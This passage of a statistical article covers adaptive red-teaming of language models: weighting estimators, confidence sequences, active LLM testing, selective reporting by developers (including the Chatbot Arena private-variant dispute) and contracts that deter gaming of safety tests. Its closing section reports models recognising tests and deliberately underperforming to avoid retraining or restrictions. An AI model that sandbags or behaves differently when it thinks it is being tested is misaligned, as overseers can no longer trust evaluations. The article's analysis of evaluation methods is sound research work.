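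After a failure, the score is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. After a safe response, it is 10 with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The average score is 0.2 in both cases. For any failure rate *p* and any history, the average is *e* × *p* × (1/*e*) = *p*, so the score is unbiased under every rule that gives A a known, positive chance of being chosen. Horvitz and Thompson described this method, inverse-probability weighting, for surveys in 1952.

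Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) say in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* that the method works over a whole experiment because the analyst divides the sum of the scores by the number of steps, which is fixed in advance, rather than by the number of probes A happened to receive.

The drawback is a large variance. The square of the second score averages 0.2 × (0.2/0.9 + 0.8/0.1) = 1.64, and subtracting 0.2² leaves a variance of about 1.60. An ordinary probe of A has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Nearly all of the difference comes from the rare scores of 10.

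| Estimate of A's failure rate | Average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0.136 | 0.08 |
| First response only | 0.200 | 0.16 |
| Mean of the first response and the weighted second score | 0.200 | 0.44 |

In this campaign, a tester who wants an unbiased estimate would do better to ignore the second probe than to average it in. The observed rate is biased but has the smallest average error of the three estimates, though a small average error is not enough to give an interval correct coverage.

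Weighting also fails if A sometimes has no chance of being chosen. Under the original deterministic rule, the second probe never goes to A after a safe response, so the score is always 0 in those campaigns and averages 0.04 overall instead of 0.2. The tester gets no warning because the calculation never divides by zero.

To estimate the deployment-weighted rate, the tester multiplies each outcome by its category's share of use and divides by the probability of choosing that category. In the earlier example, A makes up 1% of use and fails 30% of the time, while B makes up the rest and fails 0.1% of the time. If each probe goes to A with probability 0.9, a failure in A counts as 0.01/0.9 = 0.011 and a failure in B as 0.99/0.1 = 9.9. The scores average 0.4%, the correct rate, but the estimate from a single campaign is almost never close to it. In about 90% of campaigns with 1,000 probes, B produces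 no failures and the estimate is close to 0.3%. In most of the others, B produces one failure and the estimate is about 1.3%.

Adaptive rules can produce far larger weights than these. Zhang and colleagues' system uses Thompson sampling with Beta draws. Suppose a tester applies that method to two categories, A and B. If A has had two failures in four probes and B none in four, B gets the next probe with probability 1/12. If B has instead had none in 40, the probability is 1/1,518, so a single failure there would have a weight of 1,518. A minimum selection probability of 5% would cap the weight at 20. Weighting by category also does not correct for changes in how Zhang and colleagues' system words its prompts within a category.

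### Steadier weights and predictions of failure

An unbiased estimate can still have a distribution that makes the standard interval misleading. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two arms whose outcomes have the same normal distribution. In the first half of the experiment's *T* observations, each arm is equally likely to get the next observation. In the second half, the arm that did better gets it 90% of the time. An arm's weighted estimate has a variance of about 1.6/*T* if the arm wins the first half and about 6/*T* if it loses. Across repeated experiments, the estimate follows a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution, which is not normal even with a million observations.

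Their remedy is to give each step a further weight that depends only on earlier data. A score's variance is roughly proportional to 1/*e*, so a weight proportional to √*e* makes every step contribute about equally to the variance. In the two-probe campaign, the first step gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of √0.9 or √0.1. The mean squared error drops from 0.44 to 0.15, but the estimate now averages 0.16 because the weights add up to a random total. This bias vanishes in large experiments, provided the selection probabilities do not shrink too quickly.

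A prediction of the outcome can also reduce the variance. Let *m* be a predicted failure rate for A, computed from earlier data. The augmented estimator scores a step as *m* if the probe goes elsewhere, and as

*m* + (*Y* − *m*)/*e*

if it goes to A, where *Y* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe response. The second term averages *p* − *m*, so the score averages *p* however bad the prediction is. A poor predictor costs precision but introduces no bias.

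The gain depends on how predictable the scores are. In the two-probe campaign, even knowing that A's failure rate is exactly 0.2 only lowers the variance of the second score from 1.60 to 1.32, because each response is still random. A predictor that could identify which role-play prompts will fail would lower it much more.

Hadad and colleagues tested these estimators on three arms, using a modified Thompson sampling that kept every selection probability above a slowly falling minimum. When the arms differed little or not at all, ordinary intervals around the sample mean covered the true value far too rarely. The augmented estimator without the extra weights was unbiased but imprecise. Adding the weights gave intervals with roughly correct coverage, even when the worst arm received only about 50 of 100,000 observations.

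That result should not reassure a tester looking for rare failures. The simulated outcomes varied continuously, so 50 of them gave a reasonable estimate of the variance. Fifty probes of a category that fails 0.1% of the time will almost always produce only safe responses. If the predictor was also trained only on safe responses, every score may be zero, and the normal interval shrinks to a single point at zero.

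### Changing models and excluded options

Most of this theory assumes that an arm's average outcome stays the same. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, drop this assumption by treating the possible outcomes as fixed and only the selection as random. A and B each have an outcome they would produce at each step, and the target for A is the average of its outcomes over all steps. Inverse-probability weighting estimates this average without bias, even if the outcomes drift.

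A red team could therefore use the method on a model that the developer updates on a fixed schedule, to estimate A's average failure rate over the versions. The method would not work if the developer patches whatever the last probe exposed, because later outcomes would then depend on the tester's earlier choices. Li and Zhao also allow selection probabilities that shrink toward zero. For pass-or-fail outcomes, one part of a sufficient condition for approximate normality is that the smallest probability shrinks more slowly than 1/√*T*.

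Zhang and van der Laan (2025), in *Efficient Statistical Estimation for Sequential Adaptive Experiments with Implications for Adaptive Designs*, weight each outcome by its option's average selection probability over the whole experiment, rather than its probability at that step. An option can then have zero probability of being selected at some steps, as long as its average stays above a positive minimum. In their simulations, this estimator had lower variance than an earlier one that used each step's own probability.

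This guarantee holds only in large samples, and only if the average design converges. If the tester knows nothing about a prompt except its category, the method's estimate for a category is just the observed rate, with all of its small-sample bias. The method is more useful when the tester records other features of each request, such as its topic, and the rule determines how the attack is worded.

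A deterministic rule such as UCB1 gives every option but one a zero chance of being chosen at each step, and Wang and colleagues note that the usual weighting does not apply to it. In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) use simulation to find the distribution of the sample mean under the design, without assuming that it is normal. Across a range of common bandit designs, their intervals kept the intended coverage and were up to 50% narrower than existing ones. The improvement was greatest for arms that were rarely chosen, which for a red team are the categories that looked safe early on. The method needs a selection rule that a computer can rerun, so it would suit an automated red team better than a human one.

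*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) also uses simulation, but to give intervals for a different quantity, the average reward that an adaptive rule earns. In red-teaming, this is the average failure rate a campaign would report if the team ran it many times. It could help a developer compare two automated attackers, but it is neither a category failure rate nor the deployment-weighted rate.

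### A guarantee under any selection rule

Human red-teamers rarely choose prompts with known probabilities, and nobody can simulate their judgement. A tester can still draw some conclusions about the failure rate they observe.

Let *Y*ₜ be 1 if probe *t* fails and 0 if it is safe, and let *q*ₜ be the probability that the chosen prompt fails, given everything that happened before the response. The difference *Y*ₜ − *q*ₜ averages zero whatever the history, and the tester can pick the prompt for any reason as long as they pick it before seeing the response. For a prompt that fails 20% of the time, the difference is 0.8 with probability 0.2 and −0.2 with probability 0.8.

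The running total of these differences is a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its current value. To limit how far it can wander, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, start from a result by Hoeffding. For any number λ, the quantity

exp[λ(*Y*ₜ − *q*ₜ) − λ²/8]

averages at most 1, given the past. The product of these quantities over *n* probes therefore also averages at most 1, so it exceeds 40 with probability at most 1/40. Choosing the best λ for *n* probes, and repeating the argument for the opposite direction, shows that with at least 95% probability the observed rate is within

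√(log 40 / 2*n*)

of the average of the *q*ₜ. For 1,000 probes, this is 4.3 percentage points. The bound holds for human testers, deterministic algorithms and attackers that rewrite their prompts after every response.

The average of the *q*ₜ is the average failure probability of the prompts tried. In the earlier example, if 90% of 1,000 probes go to A, this average is about 27%, and an observed rate of 27% gives an interval from about 23% to 31%. The deployment-weighted rate of 0.4% is far outside this interval because the bound does not reweight the prompts tried to match deployment.

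The target also differs from one campaign to the next, since different outcomes lead to different prompts. If the model runs without randomness, every *q*ₜ is 0 or 1 and equals the outcome. The observed rate then equals its target, and the interval adds no information beyond what is in the transcripts.

### Betting against a failure rate

The 4.3-point bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of probes in advance. It does not give an interval for a single category, because under an adaptive rule the number of probes in that category depends on the outcomes. A confidence sequence avoids this problem because all its intervals simultaneously contain the true value with the stated probability.

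Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct confidence sequences from bets. Suppose we want to test the claim that category A fails 1% of the time, and we suspect that the true rate is lower. A bettor starts with $1 and stakes half of the current capital on each response being safe, at odds that are fair if the rate is 1%. A safe response increases the capital by about 0.5%, and a failure halves it. If the rate is 1%, the capital stays the same on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If it reaches $20, we can reject a rate of 1%.

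A confidence sequence comes from playing a separate game against each possible failure rate. At any moment, the interval consists of the rates against which the bettor has not yet reached $20. For a two-sided interval, the bettor splits the starting dollar in each game between betting that the true rate is lower than the one being tested and betting that it is higher.

A bettor who stakes half the capital each time needs 595 safe responses in a row to reject a failure rate of 1%. One who stakes everything needs only 299, the same number as in a fixed test, but loses everything at the first failure. A tester who then starts a new batch in effect puts in a second dollar, and would have to reach $40 to keep the error rate at 5%. Running batches until one has no failures therefore gives no valid limit on the failure rate.

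The width of the interval depends on the stake. After 1,000 safe responses, the half-stake bettor's 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.60%, compared with 0.30% for a test with a fixed number of probes. With one failure among the 1,000, the limits are 0.73% and 0.47%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas improve on fixed stakes by adjusting each bet to the variance of the earlier outcomes.

In an adaptive campaign, the bettor on category A waits until the rule selects A. The game stays fair regardless of why the rule selected A, so the tester can use every probe of A without knowing any selection probabilities. Hadad and colleagues note that confidence sequences work even with deterministic algorithms such as UCB, though in their simulations the intervals were conservative and often wide.

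The game requires A's failure rate to stay constant, and an attacker that gets better at wording role-play prompts would break this condition. The tester can still track the average failure probability of the prompts tried by averaging the exponential products in the previous argument over many values of λ. The table compares the resulting margins with those for a fixed number of probes. The average over λ is tuned to work best at around 1,000 probes.

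| Probes so far | Margin if the number was fixed in advance | Margin valid whenever testing stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 19.3 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 4.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |

An extra half a point at 1,000 probes seems a small price for permission to stop at any time.

A tester can also combine the confidence sequences for separate categories into a limit on the deployment-weighted rate. If A and B each get a 97.5% upper limit, both limits hold at once at least 95% of the time, and the tester can average them, weighting each by its category's share of use. In the example, B makes up 99% of use. If the tester has sent B only 100 probes, all safe, the half-stake limit on its failure rate is about 7%, so the limit on the deployment-weighted rate is also about 7% at best, however many probes A receives.

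The alternative is to bet on weighted scores. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (Cook, Mishler and Ramdas, 2024) does this with the augmented estimator for the average difference between two treatments. A low selection probability makes very large scores possible, so the bettor has to stake less to keep their wealth from going negative, and the interval shrinks more slowly. Cook and colleagues varied the minimum selection probability from 10% to 50%. Higher minimums gave narrower intervals early in the experiment, while lower ones did better once it had run long enough to benefit from the more efficient allocation.

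### Adaptive evaluation of language models

Researchers have applied weighting to language models mainly to save money on benchmarks. In active testing, the evaluator has a fixed pool of *N* test items and can afford to label only *M* of them. A surrogate model predicts which items the target model will do badly on, and the evaluator draws those more often. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, weight the loss on the item drawn at step *m* by

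1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1],

where *q* is the probability with which the evaluator drew that item from those remaining. Uniform draws have *q* = 1/(*N* − *m* + 1), so every weight is 1. An item drawn with half that probability gets a weight of nearly 2 if the budget is a small part of the pool.

Berrada and colleagues used versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on text classification. They kept the surrogate fixed after showing it a few labelled examples, and found that a 7-billion-parameter surrogate could guide the testing of a 70-billion-parameter target. With up to 400 labels, the typical estimation error was 32% lower than with random sampling. Active testing did badly in one case, which they traced to many wrong labels in the dataset. A red team whose grader makes mistakes could have the same problem, since a search for surprising results will tend to find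 the grader's errors.

An evaluator normally runs active testing only once, so Berrada and colleagues also devised a way to estimate the error from a single run. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. They computed the intervals with a resampling method that treats the weighted losses as independent, although the losses are dependent.

The savings did not carry over directly to models that write free-form answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried two versions of the same weighting on four benchmarks, and neither beat uniform sampling. They attributed this to the weights on items that were hard for the target but on which the surrogate was confident. The evaluator rarely drew such an item, and when it did, the item's very large weight dominated the estimate.

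Liu and colleagues replaced the weights with groups. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the evaluator sorts the questions into five groups by how much its answers differ in meaning. Each group's share of the labels depends on its size and on how variable its results are likely to be. This approximates Neyman allocation, the rule behind the earlier split of 38 probes to A and 262 to B. The evaluator then samples at random within each group and weights the group averages by size. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling, and the method saved 22.9% of the labelling budget on average.

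The allocation depends on the surrogate's answers, not the target's. The target's failure rate therefore does not affect which prompts the evaluator chooses, and the problems of adaptive selection do not arise. A red team could do the same by using an older model to decide how to divide its probes before testing the new one.

Active statistical inference, which Zrnic and Candès introduced in 2024, combines a predictor with random decisions about which outcomes to label. Items arrive in a fixed order, and the analyst labels each with a probability that is higher when the prediction is uncertain. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, adapt it so that the evaluator can pick any question from a bank of *N* at each step. The score for a step is

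average prediction over the bank + (outcome − prediction)/(*Nq*),

where *q* is the probability of picking that question. As with the augmented estimator, the prediction cancels on average. Wu and colleagues predict each outcome from the records of earlier models on the same questions. On two benchmark suites, they matched the interval width of uniform sampling with up to five times fewer queries.

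Their calculation of the best selection probabilities shows how much estimating a failure rate differs from looking for failures. If the predictions were exact, *q* should be proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is a prompt's predicted failure rate. A prompt that fails half the time should be selected about 16 times as often as one that fails 0.1% of the time. A prompt that is certain to fail should never be selected, because its result is already known, whereas a red team looking for failures would try it first.

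The guarantee is again for large samples. Wu and colleagues checked what interval the martingale bound would give without the normal approximation. They choose uniformly 5% of the time, so weights can reach 20 and scores can span a range of about 40. With 1,200 queries, the 95% interval extends 1.57 either side of the estimate, although accuracy can only lie between 0 and 1. Bounds that use the actual variance could give much narrower intervals, but Wu and colleagues did not develop one.

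*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses betting to build a confidence sequence for the same kind of problem, with predictions from Wu and colleagues' model. The evaluator can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. The question least likely to be selected limits the size of every bet, because the bettor must be able to cover the loss if it comes up. Under uniform selection, a bettor who thinks the accuracy is above 50% can stake up to 0.67 in the paper's units. If one question's selection probability is a tenth of the uniform level, the maximum falls to 0.095. On some of the paper's synthetic test sets, plain uniform sampling gave narrower intervals than the adaptive rules. *CELEUS* (2026) also combines a surrogate, adaptive selection and intervals that allow stopping at any time.

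All these evaluations estimate an average over a fixed list of items. This average equals the deployment-weighted rate only if the list represents real use, for example if the evaluator drew it at random from user conversations. If somebody wrote the list to provoke failures, even a perfect estimate describes only that list. Prompts that an attacker invents during the campaign are not on any list, so the evaluator has no selection probabilities with which to weight them.

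## When the evaluator or the model is strategic

Every method described so far relies on an honest and complete record of the campaign. Evaluators can be strategic in red-teaming, as experimenters can be in medicine and agriculture, where most of these methods come from. A developer that tests its own model wants a low failure rate, and experimenters have always preferred some results to others.

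Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, trace randomized experiments back to disputes between people who each wanted to win. In a text of 1662, the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont challenged his rivals to a bet of 300 florins. They would divide 200 or 500 patients by casting lots, each side would treat half, and they would count the funerals. Casting lots prevented either side from choosing the healthier patients. Some later investigators got around randomization by holding sealed envelopes up to the light to see which treatment the next patient would get. Trials with poorly concealed allocation reported effects about 40% larger than properly randomized ones. Sponsors now have to register many clinical trials in advance, which makes it harder to run several and publish only one. Kaur traces this requirement to disasters such as thalidomide.

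It matters more for the statistics that readers know the selection rule and that the rule uses only recorded results. An automated attacker that searches for failures can meet both conditions if its operator publishes the code and logs everything. An honest tester meets neither condition when they avoid a prompt because of a colleague's unrecorded test last week. The selection terms are sure to cancel from the likelihood only when the rule depends on nothing outside the record.

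### Six choices

An evaluator has at least six choices that can depend on unrecorded results.

| Choice | How an evaluator could use it | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private pilot runs | Run the whole test several times and publish one run | The published run is the only one, or a random one |
| Prompts | Drop the prompts that failed in a pilot | The prompts represent their category |
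| Stopping | Stop after a long safe stretch | The number of probes does not depend on the outcomes |
| Grader | Try several graders and keep the most lenient | One definition of failure applies throughout |
| Target | Name the category after seeing which looks safest | The target does not depend on the data that estimate it |
| Reporting | Publish only good results | Readers see the result whatever it is |

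Adaptive stopping is the least harmful choice if the evaluator publishes every outcome, because a confidence sequence stays valid and the likelihood does not change. The other choices are harder to correct for. If a model answers without randomness, an evaluator who drops every prompt that failed in the pilot will get a perfect score on the rest. Changing only the grader can also lower the failure rate several-fold, as in the comparison by Wan and colleagues.

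Choosing the target after seeing the results is just as effective. In the earlier example of ten categories, each with a 5% failure rate and 20 probes, there is a 99% chance that at least one category shows no failures, and the evaluator can then present the campaign as a test of that category. The evaluator also has some choice in the analysis, since a problem can have several ancillary statistics to condition on.

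### Five private runs

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 2% and a test consists of 50 independent probes. A single run of the test has no failures with probability 0.98^50, or 36%. If an evaluator makes five private runs and publishes the one with the fewest failures, the published run will have no failures with probability 1 − (1 − 0.364)^5, or 90%.

Conditioning on the published run cannot correct for this selection. The evaluator chose the run only for its number of failures. If the run has no failures, its prompts, their order, the random seeds and the text of the safe responses therefore have the same distribution as in a failure-free run from an evaluator who ran the test once. A reader who conditions on any of them will reach the same conclusion in both cases, although the right conclusions differ.

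If an evaluator does only one run and gets 50 safe responses, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8%. If that run was instead the cleanest of five, the correct limit is 8.8%, and for the cleanest of a hundred it is about 14%. A reader needs the number of runs to calculate these limits, but the published run doesn't include it. Publishing all five runs would be much better, because the reader would then have 250 probes, with five failures on average.

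### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, provides a well-documented case of selective testing in AI. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected random samples of these contests from January to March 2025 and counted the models that companies were testing under aliases. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. The companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release.

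Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Their simulation is harder to use as evidence, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

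Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. Its reply, *Our response*, says that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. Arena estimated the advantage from 50 tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes. It also noted that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap, and that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers had picked arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, adds that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's job, and that only the luck in the winner's score is bias.

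The two sides' figures can be reconciled. The margins for the identical copies are about 21 points each way, which implies a standard error of about 11. A gap of 17 points between two such scores is therefore unremarkable, as Arena says. But a company exploits this chance variation when it publishes the best of many scores. With a standard error of 11 points, the best of 27 equally good models would score about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high on average. More votes reduce both the standard error and this bias. Arena's figure of 11 points for the best of 50 corresponds to a standard error of about 5.

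Arena's best argument is that people keep voting after a model's release, and those votes played no part in choosing which model to release. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena promised to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. That helps, but about 60% of the bias remains if the score pools those votes with 3,000 earlier ones. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first reply didn't address the point that interested him most, which is that companies have an incentive to game the leaderboard when they can submit dozens of models and publish only the best score. The public then never learns how the other models did.

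Fresh votes also can't help if the company releases a different model from the one it tested. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* relays a TechCrunch report that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard differed from the one Meta made widely available to developers. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta executive, denied a rumour about the benchmarks after the release. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

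These scores measure which answers people prefer, not how often a model fails a safety test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that selective reporting may affect safety results too. Developers may emphasize the defences they evaluated and omit attacks that they did not run or whose results are awkward to disclose, while published research on attacks can have the opposite bias. Outsiders could count Meta's variants only because the public was voting on them, and they have no such record of a developer's internal red-teaming.

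### When selected evidence helps the reader

Readers who know how much selection took place can allow for it, and sometimes they learn more from selected data than from random data. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random observation with the highest of several. Each observation equals an unknown quality θ plus random noise, and the reader knows how many observations the sender could choose from. A French examination for teachers is similar, since candidates draw two subjects at random and speak on whichever they prefer.

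The result depends on the shape of the noise. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, the highest of five observations has a standard deviation of 0.67, so once the reader subtracts the expected boost, it is a more precise guide to θ than a random observation. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.21, and the reader is worse off. In general, let *F* be the probability that the noise falls below a given value. More selection always helps the reader if log(−log *F*) is a concave function of that value, and always harms the reader if it is convex. As the number of observations to choose from grows without limit, the reader can learn θ exactly from the highest one if the noise is normal, but not if it is exponential.

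Failure counts are discrete, but we can compare the two kinds of evidence directly. The table gives the likelihood ratio for a failure rate of 2% against 0.5%, based on a published run of 50 probes.

| Published result | Only one run | Cleanest of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| At least one failure | 2.9 | 194 |

If an evaluator runs a test five times and reports only the cleanest run, a clean result is very little evidence that the model is safe, but a bad result is strong evidence that it is unsafe, because none of the five runs was clean. This selection therefore helps a reader who intends to approve the model unless the result is very bad, and hurts one who needs strong evidence of safety.

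Di Tillio and colleagues (2017) find the same pattern in a game between a researcher and an evaluator. Degan, Li and Xie (2019) give a simple version in *Persuasion Bias in Science*. A treatment works at each of two sites with probability one half, independently. The researcher privately learns whether it works at one of them, then runs the trial there if it does and at the other site if it doesn't.

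| | Probability of a good result | Share of sites where it works, after a good result | The same after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher knows nothing | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Researcher knows one site | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0 |

The evaluator accepts the treatment if the expected share of sites where it works is at least some threshold. If the threshold is below one half, the researcher's private knowledge makes the evaluator better off, because a bad result then rules the treatment out everywhere. If the threshold is between one half and three quarters, that knowledge makes the evaluator worse off. Between two thirds and three quarters, the researcher also loses, because no result is good enough to persuade an evaluator who knows about the selection. In that range, both would gain from a procedure that made the selection impossible. A developer is in the researcher's position if it privately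 knows which of two prompt categories is safe and publishes a test of one.

Degan and colleagues had people play this game in a laboratory. The researchers behaved largely as the theory predicts, but the evaluators did not, and the researchers gained from their private knowledge at every threshold. If readers of safety reports are no better at adjusting, developers will have little reason to want stricter procedures. The theory also assumes that the evaluator knows how much the researcher could select, but someone reading a report of a clean 50-probe run doesn't know whether it was the only run or one of a hundred.

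### Making bad products unprofitable to test

A regulator can also set the terms of a test so that a developer with a bad product has no reason to take it. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) starts with a drug company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that does not. A trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If 20 ineffective drugs were tested for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective, even though the test's error rate is still 5%.

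Bates and colleagues propose to tie the reward to the evidence. If the company pays *C* to enter and receives *f*(*Z*) after data *Z*, the average of *f*(*Z*) must be at most *C* whenever the product is bad. Then *f*(*Z*)/*C* is an e-value, a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. They prove that a contract gives the regulator the best worst-case outcome exactly when it meets this condition. For a simple approval worth *R*, the chance of approving a bad product can be at most *C*/*R*.

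They checked simplified versions of the US drug rules, assuming trials cost $50 million. When approval requires two significant trials, a company testing a placebo loses $49 million on average if approval is worth $1 billion, but gains $13 million if it is worth $100 billion. When one significant trial out of two is enough, the company gains $444 million on average if approval is worth $10 billion.

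Red-teaming runs cost far less than drug trials, so it is harder to deter developers from repeating them until a bad model passes. Suppose a probe costs ten cents and approval is worth $10 million. A developer whose model fails 2% of probes can stop each run at the first failure, after about 50 probes on average, so an attempt costs about $5. Repeated attempts are unprofitable only if the chance of passing is at most one in two million, so the regulator would have to require about 720 safe responses in a row. A good model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass only about half the time, though its developer could easily afford to try again. If the regulator charged $100,000 per attempt, requiring 228 safe responses in a row would be enough.

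*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) studies contracts that let the developer stop testing whenever it likes. If the regulator pays at the end, the contract deters bad products under every stopping rule exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process, meaning that for a bad product it averages at most 1 whenever the developer stops. The bettor's capital in a confidence sequence is an example. A developer could pay $100,000 to enter and receive whatever that sum would become if half the current total were bet on each response being safe, at odds that are fair for a failure rate of 2%. After 300 safe responses in a row, it would receive about $2.1 million. If the failure rate is 2% or more, the developer receives at most $100,000 on average under any stopping rule.

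A regulator usually grants permission rather than money, and cannot undo sales already made. For rewards given in stages, Chugg and colleagues use the highest level the capital has reached. For example, the developer might earn a limited release worth five times the entry fee when the capital first reaches ten times its starting value, and a wider release worth another 50 times the fee at 100 times. A bad model reaches the first level with probability at most 1/10 and the second with probability at most 1/100, so the developer's expected reward is at most 5/10 + 50/100 = 1 times the fee.

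*Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) considers a related problem in which the developer of a new technology must also decide beforehand how large an improvement to claim, and the buyer wants that claim to reflect what the developer knows.

Private pilot runs do no harm under the contract that Bates and colleagues describe, because the contract already allows for a developer that knows exactly how good its product is. But its guarantee assumes that the developer has no hidden way to influence the data. The guarantee fails if the developer can choose the prompts or the grader, or submit a finished run instead of starting a new one.

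### Commitments, logs and independent batches

An evaluator can commit to a plan by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the selection code, prompts, grader and random seed before the campaign. The fingerprint reveals none of these, but once the files are published, anyone can check whether they match it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to note any such mechanism, and *EvalSafetyGap* recommends registering attack and defence protocols before running them. The committed selection rule can be as adaptive as the evaluator likes. Readers will know the rule, so they can check the selection probabilities or simulate the whole campaign.

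Commitment stops the evaluator from switching graders or stopping rules halfway, but the evaluator can still make five commitments and reveal only one. A public register would let readers count the commitments. The evaluator can also try many random seeds privately and commit to one that gives a favorable result. Suppose the model answers without randomness and fails on 2% of a large pool of prompts. An evaluator who tries 20 seeds, each of which selects 50 prompts, will find at least one run with no failures 99.99% of the time. The seed should therefore come from a public random draw, such as a lottery, held after the evaluator has committed to everything else.

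Complete logs would solve the problem of the five private runs, because readers could analyse all 250 probes. *Evaluation Cards* asks whether the evaluator tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and for a timeline of runs. But a log with four runs missing looks like a complete log of one run, so somebody other than the evaluator has to keep the log or check it against other records, such as the computing time used. Arena was in a position to do this, and Singh and colleagues recommended that it publish every score permanently and limit each company to a stated number of private variants, for example three at a time.

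In theory, readers could force disclosure by assuming the worst about anything missing. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman showed in 1981 that a sender who can prove what it knows will then reveal everything, because readers would otherwise assume something worse than the truth. The argument works only if readers know which results exist to be disclosed. If an evaluator reports a clean 50-probe run and may have hidden any number of other runs, the worst assumption is that it kept going until one was clean, and the reader then learns almost nothing from the reported run.

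The strongest of the three remedies is to hand the final batch to an independent party, which draws the prompts from an agreed distribution, grades the responses and publishes the result. Because last-batch inference doesn't depend on how the exploration went, hidden pilot runs no longer matter. Chen and Andrews were thinking of human decision-makers whose rules nobody fully understands, but the method seems to cover strategic ones too, as long as they can't influence the batch once it begins.

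The agreement must also let the independent party check that the model it tests is the one the developer will release, and give it control over publication. A developer that could veto reports could commission five assessments and allow only the most favorable one to be published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside evaluators working inside AI companies, describes an arrangement in which the developer has a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions of sensitive information, while the evaluators keep editorial control.

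Retests need a rule as well. A developer that fails can change the model slightly and ask for another batch. If every version still fails 2% of the time and each batch has 50 probes, five versions give the developer the same 90% chance of at least one batch without a failure. The independent party can prevent this by allowing a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a model on the first attempt and halving that chance for each later attempt. To show that the failure rate is below 2%, the first attempt then needs 183 safe responses and no failures, the second 217 and the third 252. The chance that any version with a failure rate of 2% or more passes is then at most 5%, however many versions the developer submits.

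Another approach is to let an opponent select evidence too. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) discusses a 1996 model by Froeb and Kobayashi in which two opposing litigants each produce costly evidence. The jury naively treats the evidence as a random sample but still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information. A developer and a hostile red team might similarly balance each other in a decision about whether to release a model. Even then, the pooled fraction of failures would not estimate the deployment-weighted rate.

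### A model that behaves differently in tests

Even an independent evaluator with fresh prompts has to assume that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. This assumption can fail if the model recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their models sometimes wrote, in the reasoning before an answer, that they were probably in a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, has also shown that some models deliberately do badly on a test of their abilities after reading that a high score would have consequences such as retraining or restrictions. This can make a model with dangerous abilities look harmless.

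Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests when it takes them for ordinary use, and on 0.1% when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 60% of the test prompts, the failure rate in the test is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%. More probes would only make the estimate of that 0.86% more precise. Weighting, conditioning and confidence sequences don't correct this, because many of the test responses come from behaviour that ordinary users rarely see.

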